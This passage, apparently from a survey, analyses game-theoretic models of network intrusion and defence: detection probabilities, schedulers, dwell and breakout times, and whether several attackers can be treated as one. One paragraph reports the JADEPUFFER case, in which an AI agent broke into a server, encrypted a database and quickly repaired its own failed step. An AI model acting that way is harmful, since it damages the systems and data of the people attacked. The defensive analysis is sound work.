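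Hammar and colleagues prove that the conjectures converge to the models that fit the evidence best, which may not be the true ones. Suppose the defender thinks intruders set off an alert either 30% or 90% of the time, and the true figure is 50%. With enough data, the defender will become almost certain of 30%, because that fits better than 90%, and it will never arrive at the true figure. In the steady state, each player acts optimally given its conjecture, so two players with mistaken models could settle there, each seeing nothing that would make it revise its conjecture.

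In exchange, the defender can keep up with a changing network. In tests on a replica with 64 servers and ten kinds of attack, the method adapted when traffic patterns changed. It also outperformed Snort, a widely used program that detects and blocks intrusions, on measures such as the share of attack attempts blocked and the number of client requests that got through.

The game's state is just the number of compromised servers. A successful attack adds one, and a recovery action always cleans them all. If recovery worked only 85% of the time, as removal does in the running example, the defender could not assume that every server was clean afterwards and would have to take into account how many it suspected were compromised before.

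### When neither side sees everything

Real intruders know which machines they control, but they have to explore to find out how many others there are and what runs on them. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) is a simulator that includes this. The defender knows how its machines are set up but not which of them the attacker has compromised, and the attacker knows which machines it has compromised but not how the defender's machines are set up.

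Unpublished flaws also become a kind of hidden information. Both players know which exploits could exist and how likely each one is, but only the attacker knows which ones it has. Once the attacker uses an exploit, the defender learns of it. This lets the defender prepare for attacks that a network scan would miss, though someone still has to choose the list of possible exploits and their probabilities.

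CyGym doesn't use a fixed alert rate either. The defender trains a program on normal network traffic to flag anything unusual. An attacker that probes many machines produces more unusual traffic, so its visibility depends partly on its own choices.

The game is too large for the players to compute exact beliefs, so they base their actions on a limited history of what they have seen. The solver uses the "double oracle" method, which starts with a few strategies for each player and finds an equilibrium among those. It then looks for a better reply for each player, adds the replies to the list and repeats. If every reply is the best possible, the method ends at an equilibrium of the full game. CyGym's solver uses machine learning to find replies that are better than the current strategies but not necessarily the best.

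As a test, Lanier and Vorobeychik simulated Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored group that has broken into critical infrastructure in the United States. These are the average payoffs when the attacker uses the strategy that the solver found:

| Defence | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The solver's strategy | −14.7 | 1,328 |
| None | −38.4 | 1,274 |
| Scan every 7 days, reset every 30 | −442.2 | 840 |

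The fixed schedule hurts the attacker most, but it is by far the worst for the defender because a reset destroys recent work. The solver's defence is best for the defender, even though the attacker gains slightly more than it would against no defence. Which defence is best therefore depends heavily on the penalties that Lanier and Vorobeychik assigned to lost work and to each action. In the same simulations, the defender scanned less often as the value of uninterrupted work rose. A company mainly concerned with keeping an intruder out of one database could reach quite different conclusions from the same simulator.

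Because the two payoffs don't sum to zero, the defender's equilibrium strategy no longer limits the damage from every attacker and is only a good reply to one particular attacker. The attacker's equilibrium strategy is likewise only a good reply to one particular defender. Against the fixed schedule, the attacker earns 840 with the solver's strategy but 1,044 by choosing actions at random.

### Ten thousand machines

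The original solver scales poorly to large networks because it considers actions on every machine. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) adds a small neural network that picks the machines most likely to matter each turn, and the solver ignores the rest for that turn. The number of machines kept grows with the logarithm of the network's size, and in the experiments it was four out of 10,000. The new solver also stores its earlier evaluations and reuses them when the situation looks similar.

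With 1,000 machines, average utility per machine rose from 0.07 to 0.14, and with 10,000 it rose from 0.006 to 0.010. Each result comes from only two training runs. With ten machines, the new solver's 51.5 was barely above the next-best solver's 50.0, and the margins of error were more than 20.

A higher score is also hard to interpret. In a related graph, Lanier and Vorobeychik average the attacker's payoff with the defender's. If the main results do the same, a solver could score higher by finding a better attack that leaves the defender worse off. Exploitability would be more useful, since it measures how much each player could still gain by switching strategy.

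The paper proves a limit on what the defender loses by ignoring most machines. If the loss at any single decision is at most Δ, the total loss is at most Δ/(1 − γ), which is 100Δ for the γ of 0.99 in the experiments. However, nobody knows how large Δ is on a real network. The proof also assumes that the defender can reconstruct the hidden state from its past observations, so it covers only a defender who in effect sees everything. It doesn't cover the reuse of stored evaluations, for which Lanier and Vorobeychik say they have no formal error bound.

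### What the attacker knows about the defence

If a company keeps the positions of its sensors secret, an attacker may trigger one by accident. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* compares an attacker who knows exactly where the defender has placed its sensors, one who has only a rough idea, and one who knows nothing about their placement.

In the paper's small example, an attacker can reach a target by either of two short routes, each with a 0.80 probability of success, or by a long route with a probability of 0.35. The defender can block one point on one route. If the attacker knows which route is blocked, it takes a short route that is still open and succeeds with probability 0.80. If neither player knows the other's choice, the defender should block one of the two short routes at random, with equal probability, and the attacker should choose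 between them in the same way. The attacker's probability of success then falls by half, to 0.40.

The paper's uninformed attacker is weaker than that. It assumes that every point is equally likely to be blocked and picks its route accordingly, and the defender then chooses the best reply to that route. In the small example, the two short routes look equally good to the attacker, but the defender knows which one it will take and blocks it, so the attack never succeeds. A company that relied on this result would be assuming it could predict the intruder's route.

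If the attacker has only a rough idea of the defence, the defender can also leak misleading clues about where the sensors are. The paper proves that the defender's best placement against such an attacker does at least as well, on average, as the best placement against one who knows everything. Intuitively, acting on false information can't help the attacker. But the defender has to know how the attacker will interpret the clues.

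The paper also tests these ideas on attack graphs for real products. The defender returns to check the network at random times, and the attacker makes two moves on average between visits. The attacker has a 0.44 probability of completing two moves before the next visit and a 0.13 probability of completing five, so the defender does best by protecting points close to the targets.

For the MiR100, a warehouse robot, the best points to protect are the same whatever the attacker knows, because most routes pass through a few bottlenecks. With five protected points, the attack succeeds with probability 0.025, compared with 0.167 if the defender just guards the shortest paths. For Unguard, a deliberately insecure web application with many alternative routes, the best points depend on what the attacker knows. Five well-chosen points reduce the probability of a successful attack to 0.09, compared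 with 0.275 for guarding the shortest paths. A company could therefore check whether its network has bottlenecks before investigating what attackers know.

Unlike the learning-based solvers, this method can find the exact best placement against a fully informed attacker, using standard optimisation software. To make that possible, the paper leaves out most of what a defender learns during an attack. The defender treats the intruder as equally likely to be at any point short of the targets, even after an alert. In the model, sensors also never miss. If a sensor in the small example missed half of the intruders who passed it, the coin-tossing attacker would succeed with probability 0.60 instead of 0.40.

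## Does the defender see the attack in time to answer it?

A defender can learn about an intrusion and still lose if the alert comes after the theft or nobody reads it until the next morning. Turn-based games represent this delay through the scheduler, which determines when the defender gets a turn. With full observation, the defender then sees everything the attacker has done since the defender's last turn, but the attacker may have won by then. The game therefore represents a missed move and a late response in the same way, by letting the attacker move again before the defender can act.

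### How much an extra turn is worth

In their case study, Khakpour and Parker let only some of the attacker's 14 kinds of action trigger a turn for the defender. They solved the game with two, four and six triggers, for three businesses that might run on the same network. The costs below are the price of the defences plus the damage from the attack.

| Triggers | Probability of blocking the attack | Cost, tax system | Cost, image hosting | Cost, hotel booking |
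|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 732 | 732 | 732 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 277 | 266 | 318 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 205 | 185 | 245 |

The defender is more than twice as likely to block the attack with four triggers as with two. Adding another two raises the probability of blocking it by only 0.01 but still cuts the tax system's cost by about a quarter, presumably because the defender can respond earlier or more cheaply. With two triggers, all three businesses face the same cost despite their different priorities, perhaps because the defender has too few chances to act on those priorities.

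Khakpour and Parker tried only one scheduler of each size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of how many triggers there are from the effect of which ones were chosen. One trigger in the right place might be more useful than several elsewhere.

The 2024 paper also describes the schedulers in another way, with "2-actions" meaning that the attacker makes two moves before the defender gets a turn. This description fits the results less well. If the schedulers counted moves, the defender would wait longest under the six-action scheduler and should do worst there, but it does best there. Khakpour and Parker themselves attribute the improvement to control returning to the defender more often.

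Another set of figures, in the Khakpour and Parker preprint, seems to show the opposite. The "minimum probability" that the attacker reaches its goal rises from 0.30 to 0.39 and then 0.40 as the defender gets more triggers. This apparent contradiction probably comes from the query. Under the definition in *Automated Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* by Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, the query gives the lowest level at which the attacker can keep this probability while the defender tries to raise it. Both players are then working against their own interests, so the result doesn't measure the risk. The useful query computes the highest probability of reaching the goal that the attacker can guarantee.

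### Missing some of the attacker's moves

In the running example, the defender gets a turn after every attacker move, and the attack succeeds with probability 0.116. Suppose instead that the defender notices each attacker move, including the one that gained access, with probability d, and gets a turn only when it does. Removal still works 85% of the time, so the attacker loses its access after any given move with probability 0.85d. If w is the probability that the attack succeeds, measured just after an attacker move, then

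w = (1 − 0.85d)(0.74 + 0.26w).

| Probability of noticing a move (d) | Probability that the attack succeeds (w) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.116 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 1 |

Missing one move in ten raises the risk by more than half. A better removal procedure can't make up for poor detection. At d = 0.5, even a procedure that always worked would reduce the probability only from 0.50 to 0.43.

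The equation assumes that if removal fails, the defender has to notice the intruder again. A defender who stays alert and gets a turn after every later move by the intruder does only slightly better. At d = 0.5, the probability that the attack succeeds falls from 0.50 to 0.49, because most successful attacks succeed at the first attempt.

For the same reason, some moves are much more important to notice than others. If the defender misses half of all entries but notices every failed attempt at the final step, the attack succeeds with probability 0.44. If the defender notices every entry but misses half of the failed attempts, the probability is 0.13.

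*HackAttack* (Ferragut, Brady and colleagues, 2016) makes detection uncertain, because assuming constant detection "renders the results inapplicable to real cyber conflicts". In its game, two attackers compete for ten computers over 20 rounds, and each kind of action has its own probability of detection. A player notices a rival's hacking attempt 20% of the time and reconnaissance 5% of the time, but always notices when the rival throws it off a computer. These probabilities are rules of the game, not measurements. The players know so little about each other that they often do better by ignoring what the opponent might do next, whereas a solver for a fully observed game chooses moves by taking the opponent's possible moves into account.

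Delay can be as harmful as missed detection. As before, if the attacker gets one attempt at the final step before the defender's first turn, the attack's chance of success rises to 0.77, even if the defender notices every move. A second attempt raises it to 0.94. The scheduler in the running example prevents such early attempts by always giving the defender the first turn, so the result of 0.116 depends heavily on a real defender being that quick.

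### How long real intruders go unnoticed

Much of the evidence comes from firms that investigate break-ins. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks it investigated in 2025. The median dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and discovery, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases of North Korean IT workers getting inside companies.

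Victims often learned of the intrusion from someone else:

| Who first revealed the intrusion | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or systems | 52% | 41% |
| An outside organisation | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

According to longform.social's summary of the same Mandiant figures, the median was nine days when victims found the intruder themselves and 25 days when outsiders told them.

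Ransomware attackers reveal themselves to demand payment, usually after they have locked or copied the data. In 44% of the ransomware cases, the defender's first turn came after the game was over, which is hard to reconcile with a scheduler that always lets the defender respond before the final step.

The parameter d is the probability that the defender notices a single move before the attacker makes another. The 52% is not an estimate of d, because it includes victims who found the intruder after months. A dwell time of 14 days also doesn't mean that the attacker won, since an intruder may spend two weeks looking for a database and be caught before taking any data. What matters in the game is whether the attacker was discovered before reaching its goal, and a median dwell time doesn't show that.

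Long dwell times also undermine the assumption that the defender sees the whole state once it gets a turn. Mandiant found an average dwell time of 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, while organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days. By the time such an organisation finds the backdoor, it has deleted the records that would show how the intruder got in. It may also be unable to tell which other machines the intruder reached, and therefore which response in its plan applies.

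Sometimes the defender's best response, a patch, doesn't exist yet. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at −7 days, meaning that attackers started using these flaws, on average, a week before the patch was released. A game that lets the defender patch a flaw on its first turn overstates the defender's options against such attacks. The defender might still be able to disconnect the machine, but that is usually more disruptive.

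### How fast attackers move once they are in

Criminals who want money tend to move much faster than spies. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's entry and its first move to another machine. For criminal groups, the average in 2025 was 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike's report on the year to June 2026 describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes (CrowdStrike, 2026).

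SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* reports a similar trend in investigations by another company, Palo Alto Networks. The fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes in 2025, compared with 285 minutes a year earlier. Palo Alto Networks links the change to attackers' use of AI and automation.

Suppose, as a rough estimate, that the attacker in the running example needs an average of 29 minutes before it can try the final step, and that this time follows an exponential distribution, the simplest choice. A defender who takes t minutes to notice and respond then acts first with probability e^(−t/29). Otherwise, the attacker gets one unopposed attempt at the final step.

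| Defender's response time | Defender acts first | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| 10 minutes | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| 30 minutes | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 60 minutes | 0.13 | 0.69 |

An hour would be a respectable response time for a human team at night, but here it leaves the defender little better off than if the attacker could always make an attempt before the defender responded. The exact figures depend on the assumed distribution, and an attacker who moves to a second machine hasn't necessarily completed a theft.

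### Has AI changed the timing?

Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports on the company's yearly security review, dated 1 October 2026. According to the review, AI has cut from days to minutes the time attackers need to find passwords, move between machines and steal data, but "none of these represent new attack methods".

*Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) rejects much of this talk of speed, pointing out that attacks spread without human help long before current AI. Its author, Marcus Hutchins, has spent years fighting automated attacks. In 2017 he stopped the WannaCry ransomware, which infected computers by itself, and he traces such attacks back to a student's program in 1988. He also disputes security vendors' claim that only AI can stop AI-driven attacks. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches became a direct result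 of AI, and blames most intrusions on human and organisational failures.

A 2026 case suggests that AI may help automated attacks recover from unexpected errors. Researchers at the security firm Sysdig described an attack, JADEPUFFER, in which an AI agent broke into a server and encrypted a database. SC Media reports that the agent failed to create an administrator account, then produced a working fix 31 seconds later. A traditional worm repeats the steps its author wrote, so an unexpected error can stop it. CyberScoop notes that the agent did not carry out every step of the attack, so the case doesn't show that AI can run such an operation alone.

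In the running example, the attacker's final step fails with probability 0.26, and the scheduler then gives the defender another turn. A human team would probably never get that turn against an attacker who corrects its mistakes in 31 seconds. Whether the attacker is fast because of AI or an ordinary script makes no difference in the game, so Hutchins could be right about the history and the scheduler would still be just as unrealistic.

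Figures for the speed of automated defence are much scarcer. Microsoft (2025) describes a case where defenders stopped a ransomware attack in under two minutes. That would beat the average breakout but not the fastest one, and a success story chosen by the company doesn't show how often its defences work that quickly. Microsoft (2026) expects both attackers and defenders to operate increasingly "at machine speed". If both sides speed up equally, the order of moves may stay the same, although organisations that still rely on people to approve each response will fall behind.

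### Alerts that nobody has time to read

In Khakpour and Parker's game, only the attacker and the defender act, so there are no false alarms. The defender gets a turn after a suspicious login by the attacker, but never after an equally suspicious login by an employee who has forgotten a password.

Defenders have to pick out real attacks from a large volume of ordinary activity. Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* reports more than 14 million leads a day for CrowdStrike's analysts and about 36,000 customer notifications a year, or roughly one notification for every 140,000 leads. This ratio shows how much sorting happens before a customer hears anything, but it isn't a false-alarm rate, since many leads may belong to the same incident and software can dismiss most of them.

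Attacks are getting harder to tell apart from legitimate activity. In CrowdStrike's 2025 data, 82% of detections involved no malware, because intruders used real passwords and approved software that made them look like ordinary users. CrowdStrike also reports that in the year to June 2026, activity by AI agents produced 2.5 times as many leads as activity by people. Many companies now run such agents for legitimate work, so an attacker's automation stands out less.

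Suppose a company's software flags 90% of attacker moves, but its staff can look at only a quarter of the alerts in time and can't tell which ones matter. In the running example, d is then 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, and the attack succeeds with probability 0.76. An analyst who used the software's detection rate as d would put that probability at 0.19. Mandiant advises companies to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent, which makes sense because noticing the attacker's entry is so valuable. But a team that does this will need more people or better filters, and an analyst can't tell from a game without false alarms whether the extra expense is worthwhile.

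### What the incident records leave out

Investigators can measure dwell time only for intrusions that somebody has found, so the attackers who hide best are the least likely to appear in the data. Suppose attackers break into 100 companies, and 60 of them eventually discover it, half of those within 14 days. The published median is 14 days, but only 30 of the 100 companies found the intruder that quickly. If the other 40 never find out, the median for all 100 is longer than 14 days.

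The sample also leaves out many cases in which the defender responded in time, because a company whose software removes an intruder within a minute has little reason to hire Mandiant. The two omissions distort the median in opposite directions, and nobody knows which has the larger effect.

Breakout times have a similar problem. The average of 29 minutes may make attackers look faster than they typically are, because it leaves out intruders who never reach a second machine, and slow intruders are the most likely to be caught before they reach one. The average also covers only criminals, so combining it with a dwell time that includes spies would mix different groups of attackers.

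Changes in what companies count can also look like changes in how attackers behave. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) explains that CrowdStrike's earlier hunting reports covered only intrusions in which a person typed commands. The 2026 edition adds automated attacks, so its totals aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

A company that wants a value for d would do better to test itself. It could pay a team to break in and carry out typical attack steps, then record which steps its staff noticed before the next one. The results would still depend on how closely the testers resembled real intruders, but they would at least measure d.

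### When both sides choose at once

In concurrent stochastic games, including Shapley's original version and Lye and Wing's model, the players choose simultaneously. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) calls this a "more natural model" of simultaneous decisions than taking turns.

A solver for these games replaces the maximum or minimum in each state with a small table. For each pair of actions a and b, the table gives the attacker's chance of success from the next state onwards:

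z(a, b) = the sum over next states s′ of δ(s, a, b)(s′) · v(s′).

Here δ(s, a, b)(s′) is the probability of moving to s′. The value of the state is the highest average the attacker can guarantee by choosing randomly among its actions, whichever action the defender takes. Linear programming finds this value and the best probability for each of the attacker's actions.

For example, suppose an intruder has three nights in which to copy a database, and the defender can afford to inspect the server on only one of them. An intruder who copies during the inspection gets caught, and otherwise the theft succeeds. On the last night, a defender who still has its inspection will use it, so the intruder can't win. With two nights left, both players should toss a coin, and the intruder wins half the time. That gives the table for the first night:

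| | Defender inspects tonight | Defender saves the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder copies tonight | 0 | 1 |
| Intruder waits | 1 | 1/2 |

Each player should act tonight with probability 1/3, and the theft succeeds with probability 2/3. The theft would always succeed if the intruder could see each night whether an inspection was under way, and would never succeed if the defender could see the copying start and still inspect in time. Making the game turn-based means assuming one of these extremes.

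*Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) describes support for concurrent games in the PRISM-games software. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends the method to games whose probabilities are known only to lie within a range, and calculates the worst case. This extension suits a quantity like d. In the turn-based running example, a company that knew only that d was between 0.5 and 0.9 would have to plan for a success probability of 0.50.

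Simultaneous choices still don't settle who is faster. Suppose that in each round of the running example, the defender tries to remove the attacker while the attacker tries the final step. Both attempts would work in 0.85 × 0.74 = 63% of rounds, so the analyst has to specify which takes effect first, now in the table of outcomes instead of the scheduler. If removal takes effect first, the attack succeeds with probability 0.116, as before. If the attacker's step takes effect first, the probability is 0.77, and if a coin toss decides, it is 0.44.

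Concurrent games of this kind also still assume that the defender knows whether there is an intruder.

### Putting a clock in the game

Timed games give each action a duration. *Network Administrator and Intruder Strategies* (Bursztein, 2008) explains why this is needed with the example of an administrator who starts a five-minute patch while an intruder is carrying out a five-second attack. The attack finishes first, so the patch is useless. In a game that gives each side one move per turn, the patch would take effect before the attack if the administrator moved first.

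If each five-second attempt counted as a turn, the intruder would get 60 turns during the patch. Even an attack that works one time in 20 would then succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

In Bursztein's game, an action succeeds only if its conditions hold from start to finish. To break into a server, for instance, an intruder needs the server to stay vulnerable and reachable throughout the attempt. His example uses these durations:

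| Action | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Administrator blocks access with a firewall | 1 |
| Intruder uses an unpublished exploit | 2 |
| Administrator patches the server | 3 |
| Intruder uses a public exploit | 7 |

If the attacker and defender start at the same moment, the patch is finished before the public exploit but after the unpublished one. The firewall is faster than both exploits, but it costs 20 times as much as a patch because it also shuts out legitimate users. Bursztein says the figures need not be accurate, but they show how the best response can depend on the attacker's speed.

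In one play that his software produced, the intruder attacks the web server at time 0, and the administrator blocks access to it at time 1. The intruder switches to the e-mail server at time 2 while the administrator is patching the web server. It takes over the e-mail server at time 4 and reaches the user database at time 8, just as the administrator finishes patching the e-mail server. By time 32 the intruder controls the whole network.

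Bursztein's software examines all the possible plays, 4,011 in this example, and keeps the one that best serves the chosen player's aims. It doesn't find what that player can guarantee against the best opponent, so this play doesn't show that the network is indefensible. The administrator could have used time 1 to block access to the e-mail server instead of patching the web server. Under the game's rules, the intruder's second attempt would then have failed, and the administrator could have patched both servers undisturbed.

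If the game includes clocks, its rules have to stop a player from winning by preventing time from passing, and the analyst has to estimate how long every action takes as well as how often it works. PRISM-games can handle timed games too, but only turn-based ones.

### What a scheduler can do

The players don't have to alternate single moves. An analyst who thinks the attacker makes ten moves for each response can let the attacker move ten times in a row. A chance state after each attacker move can also give the defender a turn with probability d, which produces exactly the equation for w. Either way, the result is an ordinary turn-based game with full observation, so the usual solvers can handle it. Much of the criticism of turn-taking therefore applies to the schedulers analysts choose rather than to turn-based games in general.

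Such a game can include missed moves and delays, but the defender always knows there is an intruder when it gets a turn. The game will therefore still understate the value of a better way to tell real alerts from false ones.

When both sides act at once, an analyst can make a cautious estimate by letting the attacker choose second, as Aslanyan and colleagues do, but this can greatly overstate the risk. In the three-night example, it raises the calculated risk from 2/3 to 1.

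This precaution works only if both choices take effect together. In the running example, the attacker also moves second, but the defender's removal takes effect before the attacker can act, so moving second is a serious disadvantage. The cautious version lets the attacker see the defender's choice and have its own step take effect first, which gives 0.77 instead of 0.116. An analyst who doesn't know which side is faster can report both figures if the defender reliably gets a turn after the first attempt. Otherwise, even 0.77 may be too low.

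## Can many attackers be treated as one?

A scheduler that lets the attacker move several times in a row could represent one fast intruder or several intruders working at once. Most security games don't distinguish between the two. Khakpour and Parker treat cooperating attackers as one, while Yang, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Attack-Defense Quantification Based On Game-Theory*, merge all attackers, whether or not they cooperate. They want to find the maximum risk to a network and write that multiple players "have no effect on this".

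### The argument for merging

Suppose one intruder controls a laptop and another controls the mail server. Now imagine a single attacker who controls both machines and knows everything the two intruders know. This attacker could do anything the intruders could do, together or separately, so its best result is at least as good as theirs. A defence plan that limits the single attacker to a success probability of 0.1 therefore limits the pair to 0.1 too, whether or not they cooperate.

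Researchers who check security protocols, the rules by which computers exchange protected messages, rely on a similar argument. They usually assume an attacker who can read, block and forge any message on the network but can't break the encryption. Fiazza, Peroli and Viganò (2011), in *Attack Interference in Non-Collaborative Scenarios for Security Protocol Analysis*, note that earlier researchers proved that any number of collaborating attackers of this kind can be treated as one.

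### Moves, footholds and harm

The argument works only if the merged attacker gets as many moves as the separate attackers would have. Khakpour and Parker write that an attacker "usually tries various strategies simultaneously", but in their game, attack steps happen one at a time.

Suppose two attackers in the running example share the same access, and each tries the final step once before the defender's next turn. Each attempt fails with probability 0.26, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.26² = 0.932. Removal fails with probability 0.15, which gives

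v = 0.15 × (0.932 + 0.068v) ≈ 0.141,

compared with 0.116 for one attacker. More attackers can't lift v past the 0.15 limit, because a successful removal throws them all out.

Two intruders who enter through different machines are more dangerous, because removing one leaves the other in place. If the company responds to each intrusion as if it were the only one, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.884² = 0.22. This assumes that the company can respond to both in every round. If it can respond to only one, the other intruder makes an attempt unopposed.

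| Situation | At least one attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| One attacker | 0.116 |
| Two attackers sharing one foothold | 0.141 |
| Two separate footholds, defender responds to both each round | 0.22 |
| Two separate footholds, defender responds to one each round | 0.80 |

In the last row, the number of attacker moves has little effect on the probability, which would still be about 0.80 if the two intruders had only one attempt between them in each round. An analyst can therefore merge the players, but the game's state must still record each foothold separately, because a model that merged the footholds as well would give a probability of 0.116.

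The merged attacker also needs a single measure of harm to maximise. In *Connected Subgraph Defense Games*, Akrida, Deligkas and colleagues (2019) study a defender who scans part of a network and tries to maximise the average number of attackers caught. They prove that the equilibria are the same whether or not the attackers coordinate, but this result depends on using the average. Suppose a defender checks one of four servers at random while two attackers each hide on one. On average, 1.5 attackers escape, wherever they hide. But if the defender cares whether anyone escapes, coordination matters. At least one attacker escapes with probability 0.75 when both choose the same server, and with certainty when they agree to use different ones.

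*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, a 2014 paper on protecting a set of targets, models several simultaneous attacks as one attacker with several resources and adds the payoffs from the targets. This works if the harms add up, but sometimes they don't. For example, a second thief who copies an already published database does little further damage.

Attackers with different aims are harder to treat as one. Suppose one intruder wants to steal a database and another wants to take it offline. Unplugging the server prevents the theft but causes the outage that the second intruder wants. If the game counts either outcome as a successful attack, unplugging the server looks like certain defeat. Now suppose the game assigns a loss of 1,000 to a theft and 100 to an outage. Unplugging the server loses 100, while leaving it on with a 0.116 risk of theft has an expected loss of 116, so the company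 should unplug it. The merged game can give the right answer, but only after somebody has put both harms on the same scale.

### When it helps to tell attackers apart

A merged attacker can switch between the aims and methods of all the attackers it replaces, whereas a real intruder may have only one aim and one method. Suppose a company has time either to block outgoing traffic, which stops data thieves, or to disconnect its backups, which stops extortionists from destroying them, but not both. A merged attacker who sees the company's choice will always succeed by using the method the company hasn't blocked. But if the real intruder is equally likely to be a thief or an extortionist and can't change plans, either defence works half the time. A company that can tell which kind of intruder it faces will always stop the attack.

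The risk is therefore 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on what the analyst assumes. The merged figure is still a valid upper limit, but it makes investigating the intruder's identity look worthless.

Some defences work by setting attackers against each other. In *Toward Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Gholami, Wilder and colleagues (2016) argue that when adversaries may benefit from working together, the defender has an incentive to break up their alliances by appealing to each member's self-interest. A model that merges the attackers into one player cannot represent this defence, because it leaves out their separate interests.

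Fiazza and colleagues found a more technical version of this idea in a model where two rival attackers have the same abilities but different information, and either can delete or replace messages that the other needs. The rivals can spoil each other's attacks on a flawed protocol. Fiazza and colleagues therefore propose a "network guardian", a friendly agent that interferes with attacks much as a rival would. Analysts would never discover this defence in a model with one attacker, because a single attacker has no reason to sabotage itself.

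### When merging is too pessimistic

Even attackers with the same aim may find it hard to act as one. Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, compare teams that can communicate throughout a game, only beforehand, or not at all. In a security version of one of their examples, a defender secretly leaves one of ten servers unguarded, and a lookout can see which one. Two accomplices succeed only if both attack that server.

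| Communication | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| The lookout can tell the accomplices | 1 |
| The accomplices can agree on a random server beforehand | 0.10 |
| No communication | 0.01 |

A merged attacker knows what the lookout knows, so it always succeeds. With more accomplices or more servers, the gap between merged and separate attackers can become arbitrarily large. However, Celli and Gatti found that poor communication caused only extremely small losses in randomly generated games.

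With perfect information, the loss disappears, because every team member can see the state and work out the best next move. Full observation therefore helps to justify treating many attackers as one, at least when they want the same thing. An analyst who drops the assumption of full observation should also reconsider whether to merge the attackers.

Simultaneous moves create a similar problem even when everyone sees the state. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots trying to push an object past a sliding door. Each robot pushes left or right while an opponent opens one side. If both robots choose the open side, they succeed. If both choose the closed side, they try again, but if they choose different sides, the object breaks. Robots that share a secret coin can always push the same way, and they eventually succeed with probability 1.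 If each tosses its own coin, an opponent who knows their strategy can keep the probability of success at or below 1/3. PRISM-games treats a team as a single "meta-player", which assumes a shared coin, although in turn-based games it doesn't matter whether the coin is shared.

Rivals may not merely fail to coordinate but throw each other out. Suppose that in the running example, a second intruder wants the machine's processing power and has no interest in the database. After each failed removal by the defender, this rival evicts the thief with probability 0.5. The thief then succeeds with probability

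v = 0.15 × 0.5 × (0.74 + 0.26v) ≈ 0.057,

about half the original figure. The company still has an intruder on its machine, of course, so whether this is good news depends on what it wants to protect.

### Models that keep attackers separate

In HackAttack, a game from Ferragut and colleagues, two attackers compete for ten computers, and evicting the rival is one of the main moves. A player gets one action per turn on each computer it controls, so early gains bring extra moves. An attacker can hold up to four accounts on a computer, and "cleaning" removes as many of the rival's accounts as the cleaner has there. Attackers can also patch a computer to keep the rival out, but the patch works against them too if they lose the computer and try to return. Both attackers can hold the same computer at once, and it then counts towards both totals.

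A merged attacker would have no reason to clean or patch anything. But Ferragut and colleagues didn't include a defender, so their game can't show how much a company benefits from rivalry between attackers.

*How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) models players who can discover the same zero-day flaw separately. Each player has its own probability of finding the flaw in each round and doesn't know whether the others have found it. A player who has found it can attack, release a patch or keep the flaw secret. Attacking is risky because a victim may capture the exploit and use it against others, which Bao and colleagues call "ricocheting". Releasing a patch is also risky, because others can study it to learn how to exploit computers that haven't installed it yet.

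These risks can change the best strategy. In one case, a player does best to release a patch and attack two rounds later, when its own machines are safe but many of its opponent's are still vulnerable. In another, both players should disclose the flaw and never attack, but if nobody could reuse a captured exploit, both would attack until the end of the game. Treating the two players as one would hide these effects, because a merged player has no opponent to hide an exploit from.

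Bao and colleagues define their game for any number of players but solve it for two. To apply it to the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated hacking systems, they treat one team, Shellphish, as one player and all its rivals as the other. They calculate that their strategy would have raised Shellphish's score from 254,452 to 268,543 and moved it from third place to second. But they assume the other teams would have behaved exactly as before, so the result doesn't show that the rivals would have responded like one player.

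Treating several rivals as one attacker can greatly exaggerate how many of them know about a flaw. If each of six rivals independently has a 0.1 chance of finding it, an average of 0.6 rivals will know about it, and the probability that at least one does is 0.47. If the six are merged, a discovery by any one of them lets the merged attacker use the flaw from all six positions.

Treating every participant as a separate player makes the game harder to solve. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) proposes a method for analysing several coalitions with their own aims. But *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) points out that, with several teams, the equilibrium it proposes may not exist if what is best for a team conflicts with what is best for its members.

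### How real attackers divide the work

Ransomware gangs often divide the work of an intrusion. Access brokers break into networks and sell the access to others. In a February 2022 advisory, American, British and Australian agencies reported that the Conti ransomware group had begun selling access to its victims' networks, and that another group, BlackMatter, had shut down and moved its victims to LockBit's infrastructure.

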